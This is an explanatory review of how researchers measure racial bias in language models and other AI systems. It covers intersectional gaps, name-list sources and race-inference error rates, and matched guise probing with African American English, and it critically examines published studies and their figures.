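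Finer categories also have problems. In *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022), researchers trained models with Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders as one group, as two groups, and as more than ten. They tested every model on the most detailed groups, comparing how often it correctly identified people with a positive outcome. Training with the most detailed labels did not always produce the smallest gap between groups. The researchers dropped any detailed group with fewer than 300 people, so the smallest communities still went unmeasured.

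### Race and gender together

A study that looks only at race can miss discrimination even if its racial categories are good. Intersectionality is the idea that people who are marginalized in more than one way can have experiences that no single category captures. Field and colleagues trace the concept to the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's work in 1989. Studies of race often focus on Black men and studies of gender on white women, so both may fail to describe what happens to Black women.

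The invented scores below come from a résumé screener with equal numbers of applicants in each subgroup.

| | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 74 | 66 | 70 |
| White | 66 | 74 | 70 |
| Average | 70 | 70 | 70 |

A test of race finds no gap, because Black and white applicants both average 70. A test of gender finds no gap either. Yet Black women score 8 points below white women. The quantity both tests miss is the interaction, which is the difference between the racial gap among women and the racial gap among men:

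(Black women − white women) − (Black men − white men) = (66 − 74) − (74 − 66) = −16

An interaction of zero would mean that the racial gap was the same for men and women.

Complete cancellation like this is probably rare, since it requires white men to be at a matching disadvantage. Dilution is more likely. If Black women scored 66 and everyone else scored 74, the race test and the gender test would each show a gap of 4 points, half the actual gap between Black women and everyone else.

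In the GPT-3.5 résumé experiment described in the first section, the racial gap was against Black men but slightly in favor of Black women. Weighting men and women equally gives an overall gap of about 0.07 points, less than a quarter of the 0.303-point gap among men.

Field and colleagues found that almost all the research they reviewed considered one dimension of identity at a time. The few exceptions concerned word embeddings or words that occur together. Research on images had already shown why combinations matter. Watson-Daniels (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism*, cites an audit by Buolamwini and Gebru in which face-analysis software did particularly badly on darker-skinned women. But combinations are harder to test. Six racial groups and two genders make 12 subgroups, each with fewer people or test items, and 66 possible pairs to compare.

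### Outside the United States

American racial categories can fit badly in other countries. Benthall and Haynes (2019), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, point out that a Latin American of European ancestry becomes "Hispanic" on moving to the United States. Names that signal race in the United States often don't signal it elsewhere. Field and colleagues note that some researchers left race out of their tests in other languages for this reason.

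A test that covers more than one language can be hard to interpret. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026), researchers tested eleven LLMs in English and Mandarin Chinese. The average size of the race effect was smaller in Mandarin (0.055) than in English (0.109), while the gender effect was larger (0.154 in Mandarin and 0.079 in English). Averaging over all the demographic categories hid both differences, because the overall effect was similar in English (0.133) and Mandarin (0.128). The researchers conclude that testing in one language understates some biases. The racial cues may also have meant less in Mandarin, in which case the smaller race effect would not show that the models were fairer.

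Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) instead chose a category that people in the country already use. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, they studied Straattaal ("street language"), a variety of Dutch that arose in cities among migrants from Turkey, Morocco, Suriname and the Dutch Antilles. Earlier research had linked it to people "with a migration background," so the researchers compared people with and without one. A Black–white scheme would have split the communities in which Straattaal developed and left no obvious place for people of Turkish or Moroccan descent.

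Researchers first tested 83 native Dutch speakers with a sorting task. Participants pressed one of two keys to categorize words and names, and they were faster when Straattaal words shared a key with names such as Mohamed and Fatma than with names such as Martijn and Laura. The average score was 0.99, on a scale where 0 means no association and 2 is the maximum. In a separate task with 100-point sliders, participants rated Straattaal about 44 points more negatively than Standard Dutch.

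Seven LLMs then received lists of Straattaal and Standard Dutch words and assigned each word to one of two names. Oldenhof and colleagues scored the answers as

bias = (*s* − *o*) / (*s* + *o*)

where *s* is the number of stereotypical pairings and *o* the number of opposite ones. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.87 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.80, which corresponds to about 90 stereotypical pairings in every 100. Qwen3-30B scored only 0.05. Naming the language varieties and the two groups in the prompt raised scores further.

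These scores measure an association, which is not necessarily a harm. Straattaal developed in migrant communities, so a model that connects the two may simply reflect the words' origin. The category also merges groups, as "Asian" does. The eight names that stood for a migration background are typical of Turkish, Moroccan or other Muslim families, so the results provide little evidence of how the models treat Surinamese or Antillean names. The researchers also chose models that had associated the names with the intended backgrounds in a pretest, so the results may not extend to models that don't make those associations.

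Even people's own answers about which group they belonged to were not stable. When asked whether they used Straattaal, 21 of the 83 participants gave a different answer after the experiment than before it.

### Should studies use fixed categories at all?

Benthall and Haynes argue that a system that ignores race will reproduce the inequality in its data. But they also see a problem with using racial categories to correct that inequality, because this treats the categories as natural facts about people and so helps to keep them, and the ranking built into them, in place.

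Their way out is to infer groups from segregation. Sociologists commonly measure segregation between two groups with the dissimilarity index:

*D* = ½ Σ |*w*<sub>*i*</sub>/*W* − *b*<sub>*i*</sub>/*B*|

Here *w*<sub>*i*</sub> and *b*<sub>*i*</sub> are the numbers of white and Black residents in neighborhood *i*, and *W* and *B* are the totals for the city. If one of two neighborhoods has 80 percent of the white residents and 20 percent of the Black residents, *D* is 0.6. *D* ranges from 0 for an even spread to 1 for complete separation.

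The index needs racial labels from the start, but Benthall and Haynes propose to do without them. An algorithm would examine data on people's appearance, class and national origin and find which traits divide neighborhoods or social networks. Developers would then use the resulting groups, instead of official races, when adjusting a system to make it fairer. The groups could change as patterns of segregation changed and differ from country to country.

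Hanna and colleagues share the worry about treating race as natural, but they reject replacing it with inferred groups. Race affects how people treat each other whether or not a dataset records it, so replacing it does not address the problem. Groups inferred from housing may not match the groups that face discrimination in courts or at work. People would probably read the new groups as races anyway, as customers of genetic ancestry tests do with their results. The method is also hard to apply because someone who audits a résumé screener usually has names and work histories, not photographs and maps of where applicants live.

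Hanna and colleagues would keep racial categories but require researchers to justify them. They ask researchers to choose the dimension of race that fits the outcome, collect several measures where possible, and draw on the experience of the people affected. They also want more research on racism rather than race. One study they cite examined the police data behind crime-prediction systems instead of comparing the systems' outputs by race. In nine of 13 places, the data came from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices.

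The case for using racial categories is that discrimination is very hard to find without them. Watson-Daniels warns against "color-blind" research, which avoids talking about race and so makes unequal results look neutral. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), an audit of a large collection of images, acknowledges that no set of racial categories can be objectively valid, but still creates one intended to be useful to other researchers. Broad categories can be informative. Hanna and colleagues cite a comparison by Howell and Emerson of five ways to measure race in the United States, in which a simple five-group measure of self-identified race explained the most variation in income, housing and health.

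So the two sides disagree less about whether to use categories than about which ones to use and how much to trust them. Both should be able to accept one of Benthall and Haynes's suggestions, which is to record who assigned each racial label, when, and under what circumstances. Even famous studies have lacked this information. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica found that COMPAS, a system that predicts reoffending, wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The racial labels came from a Florida sheriff's office, and one of the journalists later told Hanna and colleagues that he didn't know how the office had assigned them. For a widely used set of Black and white names, the record would state that the labels originally came from introductory psychology students' judgments in a study published in 1998.

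## Can a first name stand for a race?

Psychology students' judgments about which first names are white or Black came into NLP from a 1998 study of human attitudes. Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz used reaction times to measure attitudes that people might not report. In one experiment, 26 white American students sorted first names and other words by pressing one of two keys. They were about 179 milliseconds faster on average when white names shared a key with pleasant words than when Black names did. The white names included Brandon, Ian and Betsy, and the Black names included Darnell, Malik and Latisha. Other psychology students had judged which group each name was more likely to belong to.

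Greenwald and colleagues saw another possible explanation for their result. The participants may have been much less familiar with the Black names, and people tend to like what they know. The names may therefore have reflected familiarity as well as race from the start.

### Where the name lists came from

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, chose names in two steps. They used Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 to find the names with the highest ratio of frequency in one racial group to frequency in the other. They then asked 30 people per name, in public places in Chicago, which race they associated with it, and dropped names that respondents did not associate with the intended race. Maurice and Jerome, for example, were distinctively Black in the birth records, but many respondents did not perceive them that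 way.

The researchers randomly assigned the remaining names to nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés and sent these to employers in Boston and Chicago. Applicants with white names received about one callback for every 10 résumés, compared with one for every 15 for those with Black names. The applicants' last names also differed by race, such as Murphy and Sullivan for white applicants and Washington and Jackson for Black applicants, so the gap cannot be attributed to first names alone.

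In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan adapted the reaction-time test to word embeddings, using names from both experiments. According to Field and colleagues, the three researchers dropped some of the Black names because these appeared too rarely in the text used to build the embeddings. This was sensible, since a system has little data for placing a rare word, but it meant that the results covered only the Black names that were common in that text. Six of the 11 papers that Field and colleagues found using published name lists used the 2017 list. Later researchers did not mention the dropped names, and they seldom discussed whether the judgments of psychology students in 1998 suited their own task.

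Newer name lists draw on larger or more recent sources. Tzioumis (2018) used mortgage applications, Rosenman and colleagues (2023) used voter records, and Elder and Hayes (2023) used a survey. People who apply for mortgages are not representative of the US population, so *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (2021) reweights first names from mortgage data to match the racial make-up of the US census.

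Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) used all three newer lists in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. From each list, they took the 50 names most strongly associated with each of four groups (Black men, Black women, white men and white women). They gave three LLMs a user's name, asked for medical, salary or legal advice, and measured how the answers differed from those given without a name. The lists shared few names, but the changes in the answers correlated at about 0.99 between lists.

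The lists may agree mostly because adding any name shifts the answers in the same way. The changes caused by Black names and by white names also had a correlation of about 0.99 with each other. Because the names produced little or no average difference between Black and white users, this experiment can't establish that the three lists signal race equally well.

### Inferring race and signaling it

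Researchers use name lists for two purposes. Some infer the race of real people, such as people who wrote a set of papers. They need accurate lists, so that most people they label Black are Black and they don't miss many Black people. Others invent job applicants and need names that the employer or model will associate with the intended race. Maurice could help researchers infer race even if an employer or model would not make that association.

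A name can also be distinctively Black without being a reliable guide to its bearer's race. Suppose that 5 in every 1,000 Black people and 1 in every 1,000 white people have a certain name. In a city of 100,000 people, of whom 13 percent are Black and 60 percent are white, 65 Black people and 60 white people will have it. Among bearers from those two groups, the Black share is

(5 × 13) / (5 × 13 + 1 × 60) = 65 / 125 = 52 percent

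The name is five times as common among Black people as among white people, but a researcher who labels all 125 bearers Black will mislabel 60 of them. If the name were instead five times as common among white people, about 96 percent of its Black and white bearers would be white. For 90 percent of them to be Black, the name would have to be about 42 times as common among Black people as among white people.

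Researchers commonly label people by race only when the share of a name's bearers who belong to one group passes a cut-off. With a cut-off of 90 percent, the last name Washington counts as Black, since 91.6 percent of its bearers are Black. People named Lee get no label, because 43.8 percent of the name's bearers are Asian, 37.3 percent white and 16.9 percent Black. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* explains that using a cut-off means assuming that names are equally distinctive in every group. They aren't, and since the white population is larger, the method overestimates the share of white authors.

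### How often the tools are wrong

Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, tested the tools against people's own answers. They surveyed 19,924 authors of articles in sociology, economics and communication, then ran the authors' names through four tools that infer race. The tools were right for between 47 and 86 percent of the authors. The best, predictrace, therefore had an error rate of 14 percent. (A later review, Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, gives error rates for name tools of up to 86 percent overall, apparently mistaking this accuracy for an error rate.)

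Predictrace misclassified fewer than 10 percent of white, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese authors, but between 55 and 80 percent of those who were Black, Filipino, Middle Eastern or North African, or who described their race as "Other." The overall error rate doesn't show this disparity because most of the authors were white. A tool that labeled everyone white would have been right for at least two-thirds of the authors.

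Lockhart and colleagues also scored the tools generously. They counted a prediction as correct if any of the tool's labels matched any race the person had chosen, and they left out names for which the tool made no prediction.

Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, included LLMs in a similar test. They used the records of North Carolina voters, who report their own race when they register. The results below cover 17,998 voters, with 5,000 each who are white, Black and Hispanic and 2,998 who are Asian, so the white majority does not inflate the results. Missing labels count as errors.

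| Tool | Information used | Correct, all voters | Correct, Black voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRU | Last name | 63% | 17% |
| WRU | Last name and neighborhood | 74% | 63% |
| rethnicity | Full name | 74% | 72% |
| pyethnicity | Full name | 79% | 64% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Full name and country | 45% | 17% |

Using last names alone, WRU labeled 82 percent of Black voters white. Claude Haiku, an LLM, was right about 89 percent of the voters it labeled, the highest rate of any tool, but it labeled only half of all voters and a quarter of Black voters. Its apparent advantage over pyethnicity came from skipping hard names. When pyethnicity labeled the same number of voters, choosing those it was most confident about, it was right 94 percent of the time.

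Wrong labels also distort comparisons between groups. In this sample, 73.3 percent of Black voters and 20.4 percent of white voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 52.9 points. A tool's "Black" group might really be 70 percent Black and 30 percent white, and its "white" group 90 percent white and 10 percent Black. Then 57.4 percent of the first group and 25.7 percent of the second would be Democrats, a gap of only 31.7 points. When Pipal and colleagues treated each actual tool's most likely race as the true one, the tools understated the gap by 36 to 65 percent.

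A statistical method called BIRDiE did much better, with a best estimate of 54.1 points for the gap. It uses the probability that a person belongs to each race, and estimates race and party together. The method assumes that, among people of the same race in the same place, a person's name is unrelated to their party. When this assumption holds, a researcher can estimate a difference between groups well without knowing which individuals belong to them.

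### Whether the model recognizes the name

A résumé test avoids most of these errors because its applicants are invented and have no self-identified race to get wrong. But the test still depends on the model associating a name like Jamal with Black people, and the fact that passers-by in Chicago made that association is only indirect evidence that the model does.

Asking the model to guess race from a first name is a more direct check. When Pipal and colleagues gave Claude Haiku only first names, it labeled about 10 percent of the voters, with accuracy near 90 percent. Most ordinary first names are probably weak signals of race. But the model also refuses some requests to guess a person's race, so a missing label does not prove that a name carried no racial association. Such an association could still affect a résumé score.

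### Social class

Even when people recognize the race a name is meant to signal, the name may also suggest other things, which is the second problem described in the first section. Bertrand and Mullainathan examined social class using the education of mothers who chose each name. The figures below are the percentages of babies whose mothers had finished high school.

| | Babies with the names in the experiment | All babies in the group |
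|---|---|---|
| White girls | 91.7 | 83.9 |
| Black girls | 61.0 | 70.2 |
| White boys | 91.7 | 83.5 |
| Black boys | 66.7 | 68.9 |

The chosen names exaggerated the class difference between white and Black babies. The gap was 13.7 points among all girls but 30.7 points among girls with those names. An employer who cared only about class would therefore have had some reason to prefer the white names.

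Bertrand and Mullainathan tested whether class explained the callback gap by comparing names within each race and sex. If it did, names from more educated families should have received more callbacks, but the correlation between mothers' education and callbacks was negative in all four groups. Aisha, for example, had the lowest callback rate of the Black women's names (2.2 percent), although 77.2 percent of mothers who chose it had finished high school. Latonya had a callback rate of 9.1 percent, although only 31.3 percent of mothers who chose it had done so. Better addresses also raised callbacks, but no more for Black names than for white names, which is hard to explain if employers were mainly using names to infer a poor background.

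This is weak evidence that class is not the whole explanation. Each group had only nine names, and none of the four correlations was statistically significant. Mothers' education also reflects the background of the families who actually chose a name, which may differ from the background an employer imagines. Surveys by Gaddis (2017) and Crabtree and colleagues (2022) have since linked a name's racial signal to the social class it suggests.

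The relationship between class and names differs between groups. Among the Black academics whom Lockhart and colleagues surveyed, the tool was more often correct for people with a parent who had a PhD than for people whose parents had not attended college. This may be because highly educated Black parents choose distinctive names more often, or because Black academics from less educated families find it harder to succeed with such names. The pattern was reversed among Indian academics. A correction for class that worked for one group could therefore make the results worse for another.

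### Age and rarity

Names also go in and out of fashion. The babies in the Massachusetts records turned between 47 and 52 in 2026. An auditor who puts one of their names on a résumé for a first job may be testing how a model handles a name that seems too old for the career described. Using older records does not help because, as Field and colleagues note, the names common among Black and white children were not distinctly different before the 1970s. An auditor can reduce the problem by matching Black and white names on the years when they were most popular and checking that those years fit the résumé.

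If a name is rare in a model's training text, the model has less evidence about how people with that name behave or what they do, and it may treat them differently whatever their race. Human readers may also react to names that seem odd. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked whether more common names got more callbacks within each racial group and found no systematic pattern. They also pointed out that their Black names were quite common among Black people, but such names can still be rare in the population as a whole or in a model's training text.

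Researchers can control for name rarity by removing rare names, as Caliskan and colleagues did, or by adding uncommon white names. If a model scores those white names as low as it scores equally uncommon Black names, rarity is a plausible explanation for much of the gap.

### Spelling and tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It might process Emily as one token but divide Lakisha into three. Common words usually get their own tokens, while rare names tend to be split more often, so the number of tokens can vary with the race associated with a name. An and Rudinger (2023) compared names that differed in either associated race or number of tokens, but not both, and found that each factor affected how models answered questions about social situations.

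The length and meaning of a name can matter too. *Behind the Mask* (2022) tested systems that find names in text so that the names can be hidden for privacy. The systems missed short names most often, and nearly all of the Asian and Pacific Islander names they missed most were two letters long. Length did not explain the whole difference, since these names were still missed more often than Hispanic and white names of the same length.

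Many of the other names that the systems missed were also ordinary English words or place names. Miss rates for these names still varied by group. The miss rate for Georgia, a white-associated name in this test, was 25 percent lower than for Egypt, a Black-associated one. The gap may reflect race, but Georgia is also a much more familiar first name, so rarity alone might explain it.

### A test that ranked race last

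Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, compared several of these influences in one experiment. They gave models a sentence with a blank, such as "_ is filling out taxes for 2025," and asked which of two first names fit better. The names came from the 500 most popular for each sex in the 1980s and the 2010s. The abstract mentions six models, but the 300,000 responses came from five, 60,000 from each.

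The researchers then estimated how much each attribute of a name affected the choice. The table gives their estimates in log-odds, with the signs arranged so that a positive number means a preference for the attribute in the heading.

| Model | Listed first | Female | Older | More popular | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 3.09 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.36 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
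| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.91 | 0.25 | −0.07 | 0.03 | −0.06 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.56 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.21 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.11 |

A log-odds value of 0.19 multiplies the odds of choosing a name by about 1.2, while 3.09 multiplies them by about 22. The order of names in the prompt therefore mattered most by far. Bhetwal and colleagues rank the other influences as gender, age, popularity and race. That ranking matches the averages in the table, although popularity mattered slightly less than race for Qwen and Llama. They also conclude that all the models leaned toward white names, but the estimates for Llama and Gemma are slightly negative.

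Race may have come last partly because of the test's design. The researchers wrote the sentences to suggest a person's age or gender, so those attributes were relevant to the answer, while race was not. For a sentence about someone's 45th birthday, a name from the 1980s is a better choice than one from the 2010s, and picking it doesn't make a model biased. The names were also among the most popular in the country. The base-rate example suggests that few of them would belong mostly to Black people, which would leave the test little chance of finding a large effect of race.

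The study found no sign that the number of tokens in a name mattered, but this too may reflect the choice of popular names, which models are less likely to split into several tokens. The rough average in its charts is also weaker evidence than An and Rudinger's controlled comparison. Its finding that age and popularity often had larger effects than race is more useful to auditors. If the Black names on a list are also less popular, popularity could explain part of the apparent racial gap.

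### Does it matter why the name has an effect?

One defense of name tests is that the employer's reason makes no difference to the applicant. An employer who rejects Lakisha because her name sounds poor, old or unfamiliar has still rejected her. Real résumés also have names on them, whether an employer or a model does the screening. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge that the effects they measured are technically about how Black or white a name sounds, but people with Black-sounding names still need to send more applications to get a callback.

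Name-based audits can support a limited claim about racial disadvantage. If an auditor randomly assigns names and finds a reliable gap in scores, people with the lower-scoring names are at a disadvantage. If those names are more common among Black people, the disadvantage also falls on Black people more often than on white people. The auditor can draw both conclusions without knowing whether the model reacted to race, class or rarity.

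A name test does not measure how much discrimination Black applicants face in general. Suppose 20 percent of Black applicants have distinctively Black names, and a screener takes three points off for such a name. If the screener otherwise treats everyone alike, Black applicants lose 0.6 points on average. If it also penalizes other signs of race, they could lose more than three points on average, but the name test would give the same result.

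It also does not show who else is affected. In the base-rate example, a penalty on the name would affect 65 Black people and 60 white people. A Black resident would be five times as likely as a white resident to be penalized, which is a serious inequality, but nearly half of those harmed would be white.

The cause of a gap also matters to anyone who wants to fix the system. If the model penalizes rare names, a developer might add more examples of them to the training text. If it penalizes applicants it takes to be Black, hiding the names might not help, because the model could still infer race from a school or an address. A test that finds no gap does not rule out racial bias, since the model may not have connected the names with race.

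### When to use names at all

Gautam and colleagues advise researchers to first decide whether they want to study names or people. They consider it acceptable to study what a model associates with a name, or how people perceive the name. They call tests that use names to represent invented people only marginally acceptable, because these reinforce the idea that a name reveals who somebody is. Most résumé audits are tests of this kind. Gautam and colleagues reject conclusions about the identities of real people that rest on names alone.

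Lockhart and colleagues are less restrictive. They agree that researchers should sometimes refuse to infer race from names, but they accept estimates for whole groups if someone has checked the error on the same population. The North Carolina results support them on accuracy, since BIRDiE came close to the true gap in party registration. Those results don't resolve the ethical objection that people should decide for themselves how others classify them. The accuracy also depends on suitable data. Few researchers have self-reported race for the people they study, and those who have it for everyone don't need to infer it.

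For researchers who do use names, Gautam and colleagues recommend documenting the time, place and culture the names came from and the setting in which the model will encounter them. They also warn against confusing a description of how a model behaves with a standard for how it should behave. An auditor's test may work only if the model associates Jamal with Black people, but that does not make it desirable for a hiring system to guess an applicant's race from a name.

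## What does a test with African American English measure?

A hiring system that never sees an applicant's name can still react to how the applicant writes. African American English (AAE) differs from Standard American English (SAE), the variety that American schools and offices treat as the norm, in its grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. Three grammatical features often come up in tests of language systems:

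- Habitual *be*. "She be working" means that she usually works, and leaves open whether she is working now.
- Zero copula. "She working" means that she is working now. SAE requires "is" here, while AAE does not.
- Negative concord. In "ain't nobody," two negative words express a single negation.

Someone who used habitual *be* for one event happening right now would be breaking the rules of AAE.

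Much of the AAE text in this research comes from TwitterAAE, a collection of tweets that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor released in 2016. They linked the tweets' recorded locations to census figures on the racial make-up of neighborhoods. A statistical model then learned which words were typical of Black neighborhoods and estimated how closely each tweet matched that language. According to Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, the TwitterAAE researchers predicted 830,000 tweets to be in AAE.

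The estimate describes a tweet's language and was not meant to identify its author's race. In a mostly Black neighborhood, a white resident's tweets may score high and a Black resident's may score low. Later work has sometimes blurred this distinction. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* calls the collection a corpus of tweets by native AAE speakers, although nobody asked the people who wrote the tweets which dialect they spoke.

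### How matched guise probing works

Since the 1960s, researchers have studied attitudes to language by playing recordings in two languages or dialects and asking listeners to judge the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted this technique to language models and called it matched guise probing. It has four steps:

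1. Take a text in AAE and a version of it in SAE. In one pair, a tweet about bad dreams ends "cus they be feelin too real" in AAE and "because they feel too real" in SAE.
2. Put each text into the same prompt, such as: A person who says "…" tends to be
3. Record the probability that the model gives to a trait, such as "lazy," as the next word.
4. Take the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, and average it over all pairs.

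For a trait *x* and *n* pairs of texts, the score is

*q*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ log [ *p*(*x* | AAE text *i*) / *p*(*x* | SAE text *i*) ]

Suppose a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.02 after the AAE text and 0.01 after the SAE text. The ratio is 2 and its logarithm is 0.69. A positive score means the model associates the trait more with AAE, a negative score means it associates the trait more with SAE, and zero means the dialect made no difference on average. Because the score uses a ratio, it doesn't depend on how common "lazy" is in general.

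Race never appears in the prompt. Hofmann and colleagues averaged over nine versions of the prompt to reduce the effect of any one wording.

The test used two sets of texts. The paired set has 2,019 tweets that the TwitterAAE model rated at least 99.9 percent likely to be AAE, each with an SAE translation by paid online workers. The unpaired set has 2,000 AAE tweets and 2,000 SAE tweets by different authors on different subjects. Pairing keeps the meaning fixed, while the unpaired tweets are closer to what a system would process in practice, because people who write in different dialects also tend to write about different things.

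### Traits, jobs and verdicts

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models. GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 date from 2019 and 2020, and the newest was a 2023 version of GPT-4. All five are far behind current systems.

The traits came from studies that began in 1933, in which Americans picked the five adjectives that best described various ethnic groups. For GPT-4, the five traits most strongly tied to AAE were "suspicious," "aggressive," "loud," "rude" and "ignorant." When the prompt described a person as Black instead of quoting a tweet, the top five were "passionate," "intelligent," "ambitious," "artistic" and "brilliant." A test that only named the race would have missed these negative associations.

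Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' hidden stereotypes were more negative than any that researchers had recorded in people. This compares two different quantities. People surveyed in 1933 chose the words they thought fitted best, whereas the models' words were ranked by how many times more likely each became. If the probability of "dirty" rises from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, the word gets a high score even though the model would almost never use it. The people were also responding to the name of a group, while the models were responding to tweets.

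For jobs, the researchers replaced the traits with 84 occupations. The average score was −0.046, so a typical occupation was between 4 and 5 percent less likely after AAE text. The occupations least tied to AAE included professor, psychologist and economist, and those most tied to it included cook, soldier and guard. Across the 65 occupations with a prestige rating, a stronger tie to AAE went with lower prestige:

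predicted change in prestige = −7.8 × change in *q*

Prestige runs from 1 to 9, and the association scores had a standard deviation of 0.053. An occupation one standard deviation more strongly associated with AAE was about 0.4 points less prestigious. The association accounted for 19 percent of the variation in prestige.

This result comes from the older models. For GPT-3.5, the association accounted for 2 percent of the variation and was not statistically significant, perhaps because this model linked AAE so strongly to music and entertainment. The researchers could not run the analysis on GPT-4 because OpenAI did not release the required probabilities.

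To test verdicts, the researchers told each model that a person was accused of an unspecified crime and quoted a tweet as the person's statement. They then checked whether "convicted" or "acquitted" was more likely, after correcting for how likely each word was without the tweet. In a second test, the person had committed first-degree murder, and the choice was between a life sentence and a death sentence. The figures below are percentages of texts.

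| Model | Convicted, AAE | Convicted, SAE | Death, AAE | Death, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67.3 | 63.6 | 39.4 | 29.2 |
| RoBERTa | 72.7 | 60.9 | 33.4 | 30.0 |
| T5 | not tested | not tested | 13.1 | 13.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-4 | 49.8 | 35.3 | 10.5 | 6.2 |
| Overall | 68.7 | 62.1 | 27.7 | 22.8 |

The gaps between the rates for AAE and SAE text are more informative than the rates themselves. Conviction rates for AAE text ranged from 37 percent in the smallest version of GPT-2 to 94 percent in a larger one, a spread one might expect when the only evidence is a tweet about something else. The direction of the gaps was fairly consistent, but two of the 12 model versions, one of RoBERTa and one of T5, chose the death penalty significantly more often for SAE text.

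No court uses a model in this way, so the experiment doesn't measure allocational harm. It is better evidence of representational harm, because the models associated a way of writing with guilt.

### What else changed in the paired tweets

The paired test shows an effect of dialect only if the two versions differ in nothing else. Harvey and colleagues found that the instructions given to the translators asked for more than a change of dialect. The translators had to spell out acronyms such as "lol," correct the punctuation and remove emoticons, so the SAE versions are also more formal. Many translators went beyond the instructions and removed contractions.

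The workers were also told to keep swear words, but they often took them out. Harvey and colleagues searched for ten common swear words and found that the AAE tweet contained more of them in over 10 percent of pairs. The search left out the n-word, which workers had to replace, so the full difference in words that can look offensive is larger. Earlier research found that toxic prompts are more likely to draw toxic responses from a model, and a person who swears may seem "rude" in any dialect.

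A rough calculation shows how much the swearing could explain. Hofmann and colleagues summarize a model's stereotypes with a number that can be called stereotype strength, which is the average *q* of the adjectives that people associated with Black Americans in 1933 minus the average *q* of the other adjectives. On the paired tweets it was 0.097 for the three older models. If extra swearing in 10 percent of the pairs produced all of this, stereotype strength in those pairs would have to average 0.97, which would mean that the swearing made the stereotypical adjectives about 2.6 times as likely relative to the others. That is a large effect for a list that includes "musical" and "religious" as well as "ignorant" and "lazy." Formality is a bigger worry than swearing, because the instructions could have changed it in almost every pair.

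### How much of the finding survives

The unpaired tweets provide one check because nobody translated them, so translators cannot have tidied up the SAE side. Harvey and colleagues themselves suggest TwitterAAE's non-AAE tweets as a better comparison. The table compares the two sets, with figures in percent and gaps in percentage points. The last row comes from a further test in which the question was whether the author had a high or low IQ.

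| Outcome | Paired: AAE | Paired: SAE | Gap | Unpaired: AAE | Unpaired: SAE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convicted | 67.6 | 59.1 | 8.5 | 70.9 | 68.2 | 2.7 |
| Sentenced to death | 27.3 | 24.3 | 3.0 | 28.4 | 19.9 | 8.5 |
| Low IQ | 65.2 | 60.5 | 4.7 | 70.7 | 59.9 | 10.8 |

All the gaps are in the same direction, so the translations can't be the whole explanation. But the gap in convictions is about two-thirds smaller in the unpaired tweets, while the gap in death sentences is nearly three times as large. The unpaired tweets also differ in subject, and perhaps in how much their authors swear, so using them replaces one set of uncontrolled differences with another.

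The trait scores from the two sets of tweets correlated at between 0.70 and 0.83 in the older models. Agreement was weakest in GPT-3.5, where the correlation was only 0.19, which is poor convergent validity for two versions of the same test. The correlation was low mainly because traits such as "musical" and "artistic" scored high with the paired tweets but not with the others.

In a second check that comes closer to isolating dialect, Hofmann and colleagues built pairs of short phrases that differed in a single feature, such as "she be drinking" and "she's usually drinking." The phrases contain no swearing, emoticons or translated slang. All eight features raised stereotype strength above zero. Habitual *be* had the largest effect (0.111), zero copula had a moderate one (0.058), and leaving the *s* off "she sings" had the smallest (0.013). An effect of 0.111 makes the stereotypical adjectives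 about 12 percent more likely relative to the others.

They also used a program to insert AAE features into SAE sentences. Sentences with at least three features had a stereotype strength of 0.069, compared with 0.029 for sentences with one. For GPT-3.5, one of the models tested, the figures were 0.174 and 0.072. These results suggest that tests using tweets chosen for being 99.9 percent likely to be AAE may exaggerate the effect of the lighter AAE that many people write.

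To test whether the models respond negatively to any departure from SAE, the researchers scrambled SAE tweets by randomly inserting, deleting or replacing letters and words, changing about a quarter of the words. The scrambled tweets had a stereotype strength of 0.048, about half that of the AAE tweets. Some random changes produce AAE features, such as a missing "is," so dialect may still account for part of the 0.048. An invented error that doesn't occur in AAE, "he am going," had no effect.

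Other dialects had smaller effects. On a set of translated stories, stereotype strength was 0.029 for AAE, 0.015 for Appalachian English and 0.006 for Indian English. Only the Indian English value was not significantly different from zero. Appalachian English comes from a mostly white region and doesn't signal that its speaker is Black, but its effect was about half as large as that of AAE. The two dialects share features such as "ain't," and Americans hold some similar stereotypes about their speakers.

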